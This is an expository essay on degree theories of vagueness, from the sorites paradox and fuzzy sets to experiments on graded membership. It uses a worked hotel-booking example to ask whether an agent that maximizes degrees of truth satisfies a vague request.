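# Degrees of truth and maximizing how far a vague intention is satisfied

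## Vague instructions and degrees of truth

A word is vague when it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Tall", "quiet", "near" and "child" are vague, and so are most of the words people use to say what they want. Degree theories of vagueness hold that a statement about a borderline case can be partly true. They give every statement a degree of truth from 0 (fully false) to 1 (fully true), with statements about borderline cases in between. If they are right, an action can fulfil a vague instruction to degree 0.7, say, and one could follow the instruction by choosing the available action with the highest degree. Whether that is sensible depends first on what the numbers represent.

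### Borderline cases and the sorites

A case is borderline in the strict sense only if no possible inquiry would settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom nobody can classify as obese or not obese by looking at him. His mother may well settle the matter by calculating his body mass index or consulting a weight chart, and if she can, he is not a borderline case. A man 1.8 metres tall is a borderline case of "tall" because even knowing his height to the millimetre does not settle whether he is tall.

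In a 1902 dictionary entry, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined vagueness in terms of the speaker. A proposition is vague, he wrote, when it is intrinsically uncertain whether the speaker, had he considered certain possible situations, would have counted them as allowed or excluded. The uncertainty comes from the speaker's unsettled habits of language, not the hearer's ignorance. If an assistant told to book a quiet hotel finds one with faint traffic noise, it may ask the traveller whether that counts as quiet. The answer may be a new decision rather than a report of what the traveller originally meant, because the original intention did not settle the case.

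An intention can be vague, just as a sentence can, because vagueness is not confined to words. Rayo (2005) complains in *Vague Representation* that philosophers discuss public language almost exclusively, although vagueness affects representation in general. Bertrand Russell had already observed in 1923 that maps and pictures can be vague.

The sorites paradox turns borderline cases into a philosophical problem. A one-day-old human being is a child. If a human being is a child on a given day, he or she is still a child the day after. Therefore a human being 36,500 days old is a child. The conclusion is plainly false, since it concerns someone aged a hundred, and the first premise is plainly true, so the fault must lie in the second. But in classical logic, denying the second premise means asserting that there is a particular day on which a person is a child and after which he or she is not,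 which hardly anyone believes.

Epistemicists accept that the day exists but say nobody can know which it is. Supervaluationists such as Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, count a vague statement as true only if it is true under every admissible way of making it precise. Contextualists hold that the boundary shifts with the conversation.

The degree theorist says instead that "is a child" gradually becomes less true of a person as she ages. Suppose, for illustration, that its truth falls evenly from degree 1 at 4,000 days (about eleven years) to degree 0 at 7,000 days (about nineteen), a drop of 1/3,000 each day. On the usual degree-theoretic rule for "if", a conditional falls short of full truth by the amount that its second part is less true than its first. So "if she is a child today, she will be a child tomorrow" is true to about degree 0.9997 even at its lowest, which is why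 it sounds right. But over three thousand such conditionals, the shortfalls add up to 1, which is enough to take the argument from a fully true premise to a fully false conclusion.

### From many-valued logic to fuzzy sets

That rule for "if" goes back to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, who published a logic with three truth values in 1920 and extended it to infinitely many values in a 1930 paper with Alfred Tarski. He was thinking about statements about the future, not vague ones. The application to vague classes came from engineering. Zadeh (1964), in *Fuzzy Sets*, a Berkeley technical report published as a journal article the following year, started from the observation that "the class of tall men" is not a set in the mathematical sense, although people constantly reason with such classes, especially when they recognize patterns.

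Zadeh's remedy was the membership function, a rule that gives each object a grade between 0 and 1 for belonging to the class. An ordinary set is the special case in which the only grades are 0 and 1. For the class of numbers much greater than 1, he suggested grade 0 for 1, 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He described this characterization as "precise, albeit subjective", and both the precision and the subjectivity have caused problems since. In a footnote he added that reading the grades as truth values gives a logic with a continuum of truth values. On this reading, if a man belongs to the class of tall men to degree 0.7, then "he is tall" is 0.7 true.

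The computer scientist Joseph Goguen worked out the logical side in *The logic of inexact concepts* (1969). Belohlavek, who assessed Goguen's contribution fifty years later, notes that he seems not to have known the existing work on Łukasiewicz logic and reinvented some of its definitions. The two traditions were connected only later. Engineers took up fuzzy sets enthusiastically, but most philosophers did not, and some of them came to take degrees of truth seriously only because of a different kind of argument.

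### Smith's argument that similar cases must be similar in truth

That argument comes from the philosopher Nicholas Smith. In *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008) he contrasts "heavy", which is vague, with "weighs over 20 kilograms", which is not. On his account, "heavy" is vague because it satisfies a principle he calls Closeness: if two things are very similar in the respects that matter for a word, then statements that apply the word to them are very similar in respect of truth. Two suitcases a gram apart are nearly the same in weight, so "this one is heavy" and "that one is heavy" must be nearly the same in truth. "Weighs over 20 kilograms" violates the principle because, at the limit, one extra gram changes the statement from false to true.

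Closeness is weaker than Tolerance, the principle that drives the sorites paradox. Tolerance requires very similar cases to be *identical* in truth, whereas Closeness allows small differences that can add up over many steps. Smith thinks people often act as if they believed Tolerance because, given Closeness, doing so causes almost no error over a few steps, and that this is why the paradox is so convincing.

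In a row of suitcases, each a gram heavier than the last, the first is light enough for a child to lift and the last is too heavy for anyone. If there are only two truth values, a vague claim about a suitcase's weight must switch from one to the other between some pair of neighbours. Smith calls this sudden switch a jolt. He argues that a single middle value would not remove it, because truth and falsity are too far apart for anything to be very close to both. Avoiding jolts therefore requires many intermediate values, though Smith does not claim to know how many. He uses the whole continuum from 0 to 1 and grants that a large finite number might be enough.

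An epistemicist will reply that the argument assumes what it sets out to show, because if statements are only ever true or false, it makes no sense to call them "close" in truth. Fermüller (2010), in a review also titled *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, raises this complaint but sets it aside because Smith offers Closeness as the core of a theory that has to compete as a whole with other theories. That seems fair, but it means Closeness will not persuade anyone who finds a rival theory more attractive overall.

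A more damaging reply is to accept Smith's starting point but deny that he needs so many values. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tolerance and degrees of truth* that whether three values are enough depends on what the middle one stands for. If it stands for a third verdict, such as "indeterminate", some neighbouring suitcases in the row must receive different verdicts, and the jolt returns. But if it marks a region in which both "heavy" and "not heavy" are acceptable, the last plainly heavy suitcase and its neighbour can both be called "heavy", and there is no jolt. They compare the middle value to the whole range of greys, which borders on white at one end and black at the other. Using fewer values simplifies the theory of vagueness, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to maximize degrees, because a theory with one middle value gives every borderline case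 the same score.

Weatherson (2004), in *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness*, a response to an earlier article by Smith, raises a different kind of objection. Two friends agree to meet for lunch shortly after noon. "Late" is vague here, yet many people become noticeably more annoyed when the clock reaches quarter past. One could say that the degree of truth of "he is late" jumps from 0.6 to 0.8 at that moment. The example is evidence against Closeness as a definition of vagueness, but it challenges only the assumption that degrees of truth always change smoothly, not degrees of truth themselves.

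Most people's first objection to degrees of truth is that the numbers are absurdly exact. Fermüller observes that we readily accept being told that Peter is a rather nice guy, while nobody could defend the claim that he is nice to degree 0.873. A theory meant to avoid one sharp line between the quiet and the not quiet seems to draw infinitely many, one for each degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Mark Sainsbury's objection that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Smith replies that there is no one correct assignment of degrees. On his view, a vague language has what Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, another review of the book, calls a "cloud" of acceptable interpretations. Each has its own exact degrees, and nothing in the way people speak determines which one is correct.

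This answer is good as an account of meaning, but it makes the degrees harder to use in practice. Anyone who uses them must either choose one interpretation from the cloud and acknowledge that choice, or rely only on conclusions that hold under every interpretation in the cloud.

### Satisfying an intention to a degree

An intention to post a letter before noon is carried out if the letter is in the box before noon, and otherwise it is not. When an intention is vague, the condition for carrying it out is vague too, and a degree theorist can say that the condition is met to a degree. An action satisfies the intention to the degree that it is true that the action does what was intended. If someone intends to stay in a quiet hotel, a booking satisfies that intention to the degree that the hotel is quiet.

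"Satisfaction" here means how well an action fits an intention, not how pleased anybody is. A traveller who wanted a quiet hotel may be delighted with a noisy one because it has a good bar, but the booking still satisfies the intention only to a low degree. An intention can also be more precise than the words that express it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks about "child", nobody can make a vague word literally mean something exact just by intending it. But a traveller who says "quiet" may have a firm limit in mind, in which case the intention is precise even though the instruction is vague. The following example assumes that the traveller's intention is as vague as the words.

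The instruction is "book a quiet hotel near the station". A room is quiet to degree 1 if its night-time sound level is at most 30 decibels (dB), and to degree 0 if the level is 60 dB or more. Between those levels the degree falls in a straight line, so a room at *x* dB is quiet to degree (60 − *x*)/30. A hotel is near to degree 1 if the walk from the station is at most 200 m, and to degree 0 if it is 1,200 m or more. Between those distances, a hotel *d* metres away is near to degree (1,200 − *d*)/1,000. Three hotels have rooms free.

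| Hotel | Noise | Degree of "quiet" | Distance | Degree of "near" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 33 dB | 0.9 | 700 m | 0.5 |
| Birch | 42 dB | 0.6 | 600 m | 0.6 |
| Cedar | 45 dB | 0.5 | 700 m | 0.5 |

Both lines are stipulated, and how to derive such lines from people's judgments is a separate question. Someone else could reasonably let "quiet" reach 0 at 50 dB. Alder would then be quiet to degree 0.85, Birch to 0.4 and Cedar to 0.25. The order of the hotels stays the same, as it would with any line that falls steadily as noise rises. But the gap between Alder and Birch grows from 0.3 to 0.45, which can change which of them ranks higher when quiet and nearness are combined.

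Cedar can be ruled out without degrees of truth. It is noisier than Alder at the same distance, and both noisier and farther away than Birch, so nobody who wants quiet and nearness has a reason to choose it. The measurements alone don't settle the choice between Alder and Birch. A theory with a single middle value wouldn't settle it either, because all three hotels are borderline on both counts and would receive the same pair of scores. A continuum of degrees is useful for this choice, if it is useful anywhere.

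### Four things that can all be written "0.7"

Suppose a fourth hotel has bedrooms at 39 dB. By the line above, it is quiet to degree 0.7, which is easy to confuse with other figures that look the same.

A degree of truth is different from a probability. Suppose a hotel is next to a nightclub that has probably closed down. The room is at 25 dB if the club has closed and 65 dB if it is still open. A traveller who puts the chance of closure at 0.7 can say that the hotel is quiet with probability 0.7, but will find on arrival that "this hotel is quiet" is true to degree 1 or degree 0. A guest at the hotel with 39 dB is certain to get a somewhat quiet night. The two ideas are easy to confuse because Smith holds that someone who knows a statement to be 0.7 true should believe it to degree 0.7. The two travellers would then be equally confident, although their situations are different.

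A degree of truth of 0.7 also doesn't mean that 70% of people agree. If a hundred guests had to answer yes or no to "is this room quiet?" at 39 dB, all of them might reasonably say yes because the room is more quiet than not, or they might split seventy to thirty. Cobreros and colleagues accept that borderline cases can draw different proportions of yes-answers, but deny that each proportion has to be a separate truth value. Joseph Halpern's *Intransitivity and Vagueness* connects degrees of truth to agreement more closely. In his model, a statement is simply true or false for a given person in a given state of mind, and its degree of truth can be taken as an average over such states. A degree of truth would then consist in agreement, but this is only a proposal about degrees, and a theorist such as Smith need not accept it.

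The last candidate is an amount of the underlying quantity. Alder is 0.7 kilometres from the station, and it is near to degree 0.5. The unit makes these two numbers easy to tell apart, but the word "degree" can lead people to confuse them, because linguists use it for quantities like distance. *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* sets out an analysis on which height comes in degrees but truth does not. On this analysis, "tall" is true of everyone whose height reaches a certain standard and false of everyone else. One person is taller than another if some standard would make "tall" true of the first and false of the second.

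Cintula, Grimau and colleagues (2022), in *These degrees go to eleven*, compare the two kinds of theory. The linguists' kind dominates the study of meaning and gives a rich account of comparatives such as "taller", while the kind that uses degrees of truth has, in their view, the better answer to the sorites paradox. Comparatives are awkward for degrees of truth because rooms at 20 dB and 25 dB are both quiet to degree 1, yet the first is quieter, so "quieter" cannot simply mean "quiet to a higher degree". Cintula and colleagues argue that a new version of the fuzzy theory can also handle comparatives while still solving the paradox. Everett, in *A Simple Logic for Comparisons and Vagueness*, instead gives each simple statement both an ordinary truth value and a separate "how much" value between 0 and 1.

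An agent that maximized the wrong one of these four would behave differently, sometimes noticeably. Told to find a hotel near the station, an agent that minimized distance would always prefer one at 50 m to one at 150 m, even if it was somewhat noisier. An agent that maximized the degree of truth would rank the two equally on nearness, since "near the station" is true of both to degree 1, so it could choose the quieter one. An agent that maximized probability might send the traveller to the hotel beside the nightclub. An agent that maximized the share of yes-answers would rank two rooms equally if everybody called them quiet, even if one was only just quiet enough.

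Suppose a traveller asks for a quiet hotel near the station. An agent knows the degree to which it is true that each hotel is quiet, and the degree to which it is true that each is near, and has a rule for combining the two into one score. Booking the hotel with the highest score may not be what the traveller meant, because the traveller didn't ask for the quietest hotel, the nearest one, or the best compromise between them.

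## Getting degrees from human judgments

The line that made a 39 dB room quiet to degree 0.7 was a stipulation. Anyone who wants better evidence that a membership function matches the word "quiet" has to collect judgments from people who use the word, and the shape of the function depends a good deal on the question those people are asked.

### Four ways of asking

The simplest question to ask people is "Is this room quiet, yes or no?" An investigator plays a recording of the room to a hundred people and takes the share who say yes as the degree. Clear cases come out at 1 or 0, as they should, and respondents don't have to give numbers. The method assumes that a split between people reflects a degree in the case itself. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness*, finds this assumption tempting but warns against it. If 60% of a sample say that chess is a sport, each person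 may be unsure and say yes with probability 0.6. But it may also be that 60% firmly believe it is a sport and 40% firmly believe it isn't, in which case nobody thinks it is a sport to an intermediate degree.

An investigator can avoid disagreement between people by asking one person the yes-or-no question many times and taking the share of yes answers as the degree. This assumes that her answers vary because the word is vague, not because her hearing or mood has changed, and that she doesn't just repeat an answer she remembers. If she is consistent, she may say yes to the 39 dB room every time, and the method will then give 1 instead of 0.7.

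Judgments about category membership vary both between people and within the same person over time. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had thirty Princeton undergraduates decide whether various items belonged to various categories, and asked them again some weeks later. According to a passage quoted in the online essay *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, the students changed their minds 22% of the time on intermediate items, such as whether an olive is a fruit, and less than 3% of the time on clear ones. But as Hampton points out, they disagreed with themselves less than they disagreed with one another, so some of the differences between them were stable. The share of yes answers in a group therefore reflects both kinds of variation, and nobody can tell from the share alone how much comes from each.

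With a direct rating, people mark how quiet the room is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the investigator averages the marks and divides by 100. This assumes that people space their marks evenly and that a mark in the middle means the word partly applies. But a middling answer can mean something else. In an experiment Hampton presented in 2004, people could sort borderline cases as "clearly" in a category, "clearly not" in it, or "intermediate", and those who chose "intermediate" gave a reason. Their reasons divided evenly among ignorance, ambiguous terms, and not knowing whether to take the category in a broad or a narrow sense. Someone who marks a fruit at 50 because she has never heard of it isn't reporting a degree of truth.

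The remaining method asks people only about typical cases. They pick out typical quiet rooms and typical noisy ones, and a formula assigns a degree to every other room according to how close it is to each group. This requires a space in which distance measures similarity, and it assumes that how far a word applies depends on similarity to typical cases. Colours suit the method well. Adjectives like "tall" and "expensive" are harder to handle because, as *Typicality and graded membership in dimensional adjectives* (2018) points out, they apply to an indefinite variety of things and have no upper bound to use as a reference point. "Quiet" does have a limit at silence, but its typical cases still depend on the kind of place, since a typical quiet library is much quieter than a typical quiet pub.

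### Predicting how blue a patch will look

The formula goes back to Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee, who in 1995 built a scale from the supervaluationists' "sharpenings", the admissible ways of making a word precise. The degree to which a word applies to something is the proportion of sharpenings on which it applies. Sharpenings must respect order, so if Bob is more adult than Alma, no sharpening may count Alma as an adult and leave Bob out. If 60% of the sharpenings count Alma as an adult and 80% count Bob, she is an adult to degree 0.6 and he to degree 0.8. The calculation can be simple for a word with a single measurable dimension. If heights from 170 to 180 cm are borderline for "tall", and the boundary could fall anywhere between them with equal weight, a man of 172 cm is tall to degree 0.2.

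Kamp and Partee admitted that they had no general rule for weighting the sharpenings. Decock and Douven, in *What is Graded Membership?*, complained more broadly that nobody had satisfactorily explained what graded membership is or described in detail how to determine it. They proposed deriving the weights from the geometry of a similarity space.

Douven, Wenmackers and colleagues tested this solution on blue and green in *Measuring Graded Membership* (2017). First, 252 people clicked on typical shades of each colour in slices of the range that a computer screen can show. From the more central clicks, the researchers made grids of coloured disks, and 290 new participants clicked on the most typical disk in each grid. They used these clicks to estimate the regions of typical blue and typical green in a standard three-dimensional colour space. They then drew 1,000 points from each region and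 formed all one million pairs of a blue point and a green point. Each pair divides the space by a plane halfway between its two points, and a colour on the blue side counts as blue for that pair. A colour's predicted degree of blueness is the share of pairs for which it counts as blue.

To check the predictions, they showed the same 290 people series of fourteen patches running from clear blue to clear green. Each person saw two of the three series, one patch at a time in random order, and had to call each patch blue or green. The observed degree for a patch was the share of people who called it blue. The table gives the patch number at which the degree passed 0.5 and how steeply it fell there, per patch.

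| Series | Predicted midpoint | Observed midpoint | Predicted steepness | Observed steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 9.67 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 11.82 | 10.79 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 7.38 | 8.30 | 1.02 | 0.51 |

The predictions are good for a model with no adjustable parameters. The predicted midpoints are in the right order, even for the first two series, which lie close together in colour space. In the third series, the predicted change from blue to green is twice as abrupt as the observed one. That series spans about twice the distance of the others, and Douven and colleagues suspect that the usual measure of distance between colours works properly only over short ranges.

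They then ran the test on 254 more people with different questions. Some people again chose between blue and green. Others used a slider to place each patch between green and blue, or to show how blue it was, or how green. In the second series, the degree fell by 0.47 per patch at the midpoint when people had to choose, but by only 0.10 to 0.12 when they used a slider. On S-shaped curves of that steepness, a patch one step to the blue side of the midpoint is blue to a degree of about 0.87 when people have to choose and about 0.61 when they use a slider.

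Douven and colleagues give two explanations. First, people avoid the ends of a scale, so even clearly blue patches get less than the maximum rating. Second, a consistent person who has to choose will switch from "blue" to "green" at one patch, so the averaged forced-choice curve slopes only because people switch at different patches. With a slider, each person's own curve already slopes before averaging. These explanations are plausible, but they leave two membership functions for the same patches, and nothing in the data shows that one of them gives the degrees of truth. The better fit between predictions and forced choices doesn't settle which one does. As Douven and colleagues point out, the model and the forced-choice question both allow only blue and green, so a person who would naturally have said "turquoise" had no way to say so.

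### Does a rating measure membership or typicality?

A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but a penguin is just as much a bird. In 1997, Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used cases like this to argue that typicality and degree of membership are distinct and have different psychological bases. They added that membership cannot exceed 1, while typicality may have no upper limit. A perfect apple that is also perfectly red is an even better example of a red apple than of an apple, and if it is also round and shiny, it is a still better example of a round, shiny red apple. The more hateful a bully becomes, the better an example of a bully he is. Kamp and Partee also concluded that typicality needs a separate account, because a proportion of sharpenings cannot exceed 1 and so cannot distinguish a robin from a penguin.

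The difference between how quiet a hotel is and how typical it is of quiet hotels matters to anyone who uses ratings to choose one. Suppose people rate how good an example of a quiet hotel each one is. A country inn with thick carpets will do well. An airport hotel with triple glazing may do badly, even if its bedrooms are at 25 dB and nobody who slept there would deny that they were quiet, because it is an atypical quiet hotel, just as a penguin is an atypical bird. An agent that maximized these ratings would choose an inn at 32 dB over the airport hotel.

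Hampton accepts that typicality and membership are different measures but denies that they need different bases. Higher notes on a piano are better examples of a high note all the way up the keyboard. "High" itself becomes a fully correct description well before the top and stays so. Yet both judgments plainly depend on pitch. In the same way, he argues, both typicality and membership can depend on how similar something is to the typical cases. Typicality keeps rising with similarity. Membership stays at 0 up to some level of similarity *L*, rises through a borderline region, and stays at 1 above a level *H*. One curve he suggests for similarity *S* in the borderline region is

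- 2((*S* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*))² in the lower half
- 1 − 2((*H* − *S*)/(*H* − *L*))² in the upper half

This curve rises smoothly from 0 and levels off smoothly at 1, so there is no sharp line between clear and borderline cases. His evidence comes from McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, in which separate groups of students judged typicality and membership. Across 482 items in 17 categories, as average typicality increases, the share of yes answers about membership stays low at first, climbs through the middle and flattens near 1, much as the model requires.

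Hampton also asks where Kamp and Partee's orderings come from. Height orders men for "tall", but no such dimension explains why tomatoes and avocados are fruit to a higher degree than pumpkins and olives. He thinks only similarity to typical fruit could explain this, and similarity also determines typicality. In the version that Douven and colleagues tested, similarity to typical cases supplies the ordering, so by then the two approaches had more in common than the original dispute suggests.

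Hampton seems right to reply to Osherson and Smith that a difference in range doesn't prove a difference in basis. But this doesn't justify using typicality ratings as degrees of truth. On his own model, the ratings must first be converted, and the conversion depends on *L* and *H*, which come from people's yes-or-no answers.

For now, human judgments support the order of the degrees much better than the distances between them. If heights from 170 to 180 cm are borderline, the even weighting makes the man of 172 cm tall to degree 0.2, while Hampton's curve, applied to height over the same range, makes him tall to degree 0.08. Both functions give him a higher degree than a man of 171 cm and a lower one than a man of 173 cm. Osherson and Smith asked what could justify a degree of 0.85 rather than 0.91. Hampton replies that someone living before thermometers could have asked the same about temperature,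 and that a better theory of how people judge similarity may one day provide a proper scale, though he concedes that no theory of measurement yet does so.

### Grading odd numbers

People can reliably rate how well an item fits their idea or image of a category. Psychologists such as Rosch and Mervis relied on this, and many took graded ratings as a sign that the category itself has no sharp boundary. An experiment cast doubt on that inference before anyone argued over how to convert ratings into degrees. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated one of Rosch's rating experiments with the usual categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and added some that have definitions, including odd number, even number and plane geometry figure. People graded the members of these too. For instance, they rated some odd numbers as better examples than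 others. In a second experiment, they were quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged to the category.

To check whether the participants had a confused idea of oddness, Armstrong and colleagues ran a third experiment in which they first asked new participants whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. The participants judged that being an odd number is not, but in the rating task that followed they still gave some odd numbers higher ratings than others.

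A graded rating doesn't imply a degree of truth. If people give 91 a middling rating as an odd number, it doesn't follow that "91 is odd" is only partly true, as those people would readily agree. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a concept may come with a separate procedure for recognizing instances, which would explain how people can grade what they know to be all or nothing.

The result shows that we cannot tell from ratings whether being a fruit, or being quiet, is all or nothing, because the ratings look graded either way. Other evidence can help. People disagree and change their minds about whether an olive is a fruit, but nobody who understands the question does that about whether 91 is odd. By that test, "quiet" is much more like "fruit" than like "odd". It is also reasonable to ask raters whether being quiet comes in degrees before asking them for a degree. But even for a word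 that passes both tests, a rating of 0.7 may still reflect how typical the room is of quiet rooms.

The experiment also shows a limit of Hampton's model. Similarity to typical odd numbers has nothing to do with whether a number is odd, even if it affects the ratings. Hampton allows that people define some concepts by stipulation, especially where law or commerce needs a precise boundary, and he proposes his model for the others.

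### What may the police officer infer?

Critics of fuzzy logic have asked what anyone could do with a degree of truth after being told it. Several of these critics are statisticians who hold that probability is the only satisfactory way to express uncertainty. In *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, Lawry (2014) illustrates the objection with a witness to a robbery who tells a police officer that the suspect is short to degree 0.6, and asks what exactly the officer may infer from this.

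The standard way to interpret a person's probabilities, due to Bruno de Finetti, is through bets. A person who gives rain a probability of 0.6 regards 60 pence as a fair price for a bet that pays a pound if it rains. A bet on "the suspect is short" has no clear meaning, because people may still disagree about who has won after the suspect is measured at 164 cm.

One reply is that the witness is estimating how other people talk. Hampton suggests that when people judge a degree of membership, they may be judging how comfortable they would feel using the word, and that this feeling roughly follows the proportion of speakers who would agree. The officer may then infer that about 60 in 100 people would call the suspect short. If he has a survey of which heights people call short, he can turn that proportion into a height. This makes the number useful, but it also makes it a claim about speakers.

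Peter Cheeseman, one of the critics, instead interpreted vagueness as uncertainty about what a word means. Suppose the witness saw exactly how tall the suspect was, but thinks the boundary for "short" is equally likely to be anywhere from 160 to 170 cm. If she gives "short" 0.6, the officer can work out that the suspect is 164 cm tall, because the boundary has a 0.6 probability of being above that height. But she might instead be certain that the boundary is 165 cm and only 60% sure that the suspect was shorter than that. She would still give 0.6, but the officer would learn far less about the suspect's height. The officer can't tell from the number alone whether she is unsure of the word's meaning, which Lawry calls semantic uncertainty, or of the suspect's height, which Lawry calls stochastic uncertainty.

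A degree theorist will object that this reading assumes there is a boundary to be uncertain about. Lawry notes that this reading comes close to epistemicism if every statement is simply true or false. His proposal keeps the uncertainty but adds real borderline cases. "Short" is absolutely true of a man below a lower height threshold and absolutely false of a man above an upper one. A witness who testifies that a man between the two is short has not committed perjury, even though her statement is not absolutely true. She may be unsure where both thresholds lie, so her belief consists of the probability that "short" is absolutely true of the suspect and the probability that it is not absolutely false. Lawry takes the degree of truth to be the midpoint of these two probabilities, and he extends de Finetti's betting interpretation to cover it.

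On this proposal, a witness with the pair 0.6 and 0.6 thinks the suspect is either plainly short or plainly not short, and leans towards short. A witness with the pair 0.2 and 1 is sure that nobody could fault her for calling him short, but thinks he probably isn't plainly short. Both report the midpoint, 0.6, though the officer would learn more from the pair.

On the geometrical method, 0.6 means that if one pairs typical short men with typical tall men, the suspect is closer to the short one in 60% of pairs. Douven (2021), in *Fuzzy Concept Combination*, cites this answer in reply to the charge that graded membership is ill understood. It is precise enough to check, though it is hardly what the witness had in mind. The officer can use 0.6 on any of these answers, provided he knows which one applies.

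### Two rooms with an average of 0.7

An agent that books hotels from survey data is in the officer's position. Suppose a hundred people listen to a recording of a room at a hotel called the Elm. Seventy call it quiet and rate it 1. The other thirty say it isn't quiet and rate it 0, perhaps because they notice a faint hum. The average is (70 × 1 + 30 × 0)/100 = 0.7. The same people then listen to a room at the Fir, and all of them rate it 0.7, so its average is also 0.7.

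One other room is available, at the Hazel, and everyone rates it 0.6. An agent that compares only averages will prefer either the Elm or the Fir to the Hazel.

That is sensible if the choice is between the Fir and the Hazel. Like everyone else, the traveller will almost certainly find the Fir quiet to degree 0.7, so asking her would waste her time. If she wants something better, the agent has to look for another hotel.

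If the choice is between the Elm and the Hazel, the agent should ask her first, or play her the recording. If she finds the Elm quiet, the agent can book it and satisfy her intention fully; otherwise it should book the Hazel, which satisfies her intention to degree 0.6, compared with 0 for the Elm. Out of a hundred such travellers, seventy would get degree 1 and thirty would get 0.6, an average of 0.88. Booking the Elm for all of them without asking would give an average of 0.7.

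The advice also differs when the agent cannot ask. If a company puts a hundred employees up at the Elm, thirty will say their rooms are not quiet, while at the Fir all hundred will have a slight reservation. Companies would differ on which result they preferred, but they would want to know which one to expect.

A yes-or-no survey would not have shown this either. The Elm would still score 0.7, while the Fir might well score 1, since everyone finds it more quiet than not. The Fir would then look like a much better hotel, though nobody thinks its rooms are fully quiet. The individual ratings distinguish the two cases, so an investigator who plans to give degrees to an agent should keep those ratings and not only their average. Most real surveys will fall between the Elm and the Fir, as McCloskey and Glucksberg's did, with some people who waver and some who firmly disagree.

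## Whether one vague condition has a most satisfying action

Suppose the traveller asks only for a quiet hotel, and the agent's rule is to book the one with the highest degree of "quiet". The agent has no other condition to weigh against quietness. But the rule works only if some hotel has the highest degree, and it does what the traveller asked only if "quiet" meant "as quiet as possible".

### The order is enough

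Choosing the option with the highest degree requires knowing only the order of the degrees. Alder, Birch and Cedar are quiet to degrees 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Squaring these numbers gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.25, and taking their square roots gives 0.95, 0.77 and 0.71, so Alder comes first in every case. In general, any function that always gives a larger output for a larger input keeps the degrees in the same order, so applying it does not change which option is best.

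Human judgments give little support for the distances between degrees. A room at 39 dB is quiet to degree 0.7 on the straight line and 0.82 on Hampton's S-shaped curve over the same range, but an agent that maximizes either one will book the same hotel.

The relabelling must keep every difference, however small. Rounding each degree to the nearest of 0, 0.5 and 1 doesn't qualify, because Birch and Cedar would both get 0.5.

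### A search that never ends, and ties at the top

Among a finite number of hotels, one has the highest degree or several tie for it. There can be no maximum only if there are infinitely many options. Suppose an agent can keep searching forever, and the *n*th room it finds has a sound level of 30 + 30/*n* dB. On the straight line, that room is quiet to degree 1 − 1/*n*. The second room gets 0.5, the tenth 0.9 and the hundredth 0.99, and no room gets 1. The next room is always quieter than the one the agent books, so no booking is the most satisfying.

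Since no degree exceeds 1, the agent can at least get as close to the top as it likes. After a hundred rooms, nothing it could still find would improve on the best so far by more than 0.01. Stopping there is sensible, but it relies on a judgment that 0.01 is too little to matter, which isn't part of the instruction to take the highest degree.

The membership function also affects whether a maximum exists. If "quiet" reached degree 1 at 33 dB instead of 30, the tenth room would be fully quiet and the agent could stop. If the curve approached 1 without reaching it, no room would be fully quiet, however faint the noise.

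A function that does reach 1 produces ties, such as between rooms at 28 dB and 10 dB, which are both fully quiet. For someone who only wants to sleep, this is an advantage over minimizing decibels, because the agent can choose the cheaper room and still fully satisfy her request. A musician who wants to record in the room might need the one at 10 dB, but she would have done better to ask for the quietest room.

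Ties at degree 0 are harder to defend. If every available room in town is above 60 dB, a room at 61 dB and a room at 85 dB are both quiet to degree 0. An agent that compared only degrees could book either, though almost no traveller would be indifferent between them. The agent should compare decibels instead, or tell the traveller that no available room is quiet.

### Two ways of being quiet

A single membership function ranks every pair of hotels, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. But some pairs are difficult to rank. At the Juniper, the ventilation hums at 39 dB all night and no sound exceeds 43 dB. At the Larch, the level is 33 dB for most of the night, but a lift door occasionally bangs at 61 dB. Many people would hesitate to call either hotel quieter. The hotels aren't equally quiet either, because then turning the Juniper's ventilation down by one decibel would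 make it the quieter one, and most of those who hesitated before would still hesitate.

Fermüller describes a similar worry about comparing statements that use different words. If someone tells us that Peter is rather nice and rather small, it seems odd to insist that one of these statements must be truer than the other, or that they must be equally true. He thinks the worry disappears on Smith's fuzzy plurivaluationism, which allows many acceptable interpretations, because "Peter is nice" can be truer than "Peter is small" on one interpretation and less true on another.

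The same argument applies to the hotels. Suppose two membership functions for "quiet" are equally acceptable. One is based on the usual noise level and falls from 1 at 30 dB to 0 at 60 dB. The other is based on the loudest sound of the night and falls from 1 at 40 dB to 0 at 70 dB.

| Hotel | Usual level | Loudest sound | Degree by usual level | Degree by loudest sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | 39 dB | 43 dB | 0.7 | 0.9 |
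| Larch | 33 dB | 61 dB | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Maple | 36 dB | 52 dB | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Oak | 42 dB | 55 dB | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The agent can rule out the Oak, which scores lower than both the Juniper and the Maple on each function. But the Larch is best by the usual noise level, and the Juniper is best by the loudest sound. If both functions are acceptable, the meaning of "quiet" doesn't determine which of the two to choose. The agent could ask the traveller which kind of noise wakes her.

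If it can't ask, it might average the two degrees, which gives 0.8 for the Juniper, 0.7 for the Maple and 0.6 for the Larch. But an average depends on the distances between degrees as well as their order. Changing the loudest-sound degrees from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4 keeps their order, but the averages become 0.6, 0.625 and 0.65, which puts the Larch first and the Juniper last.

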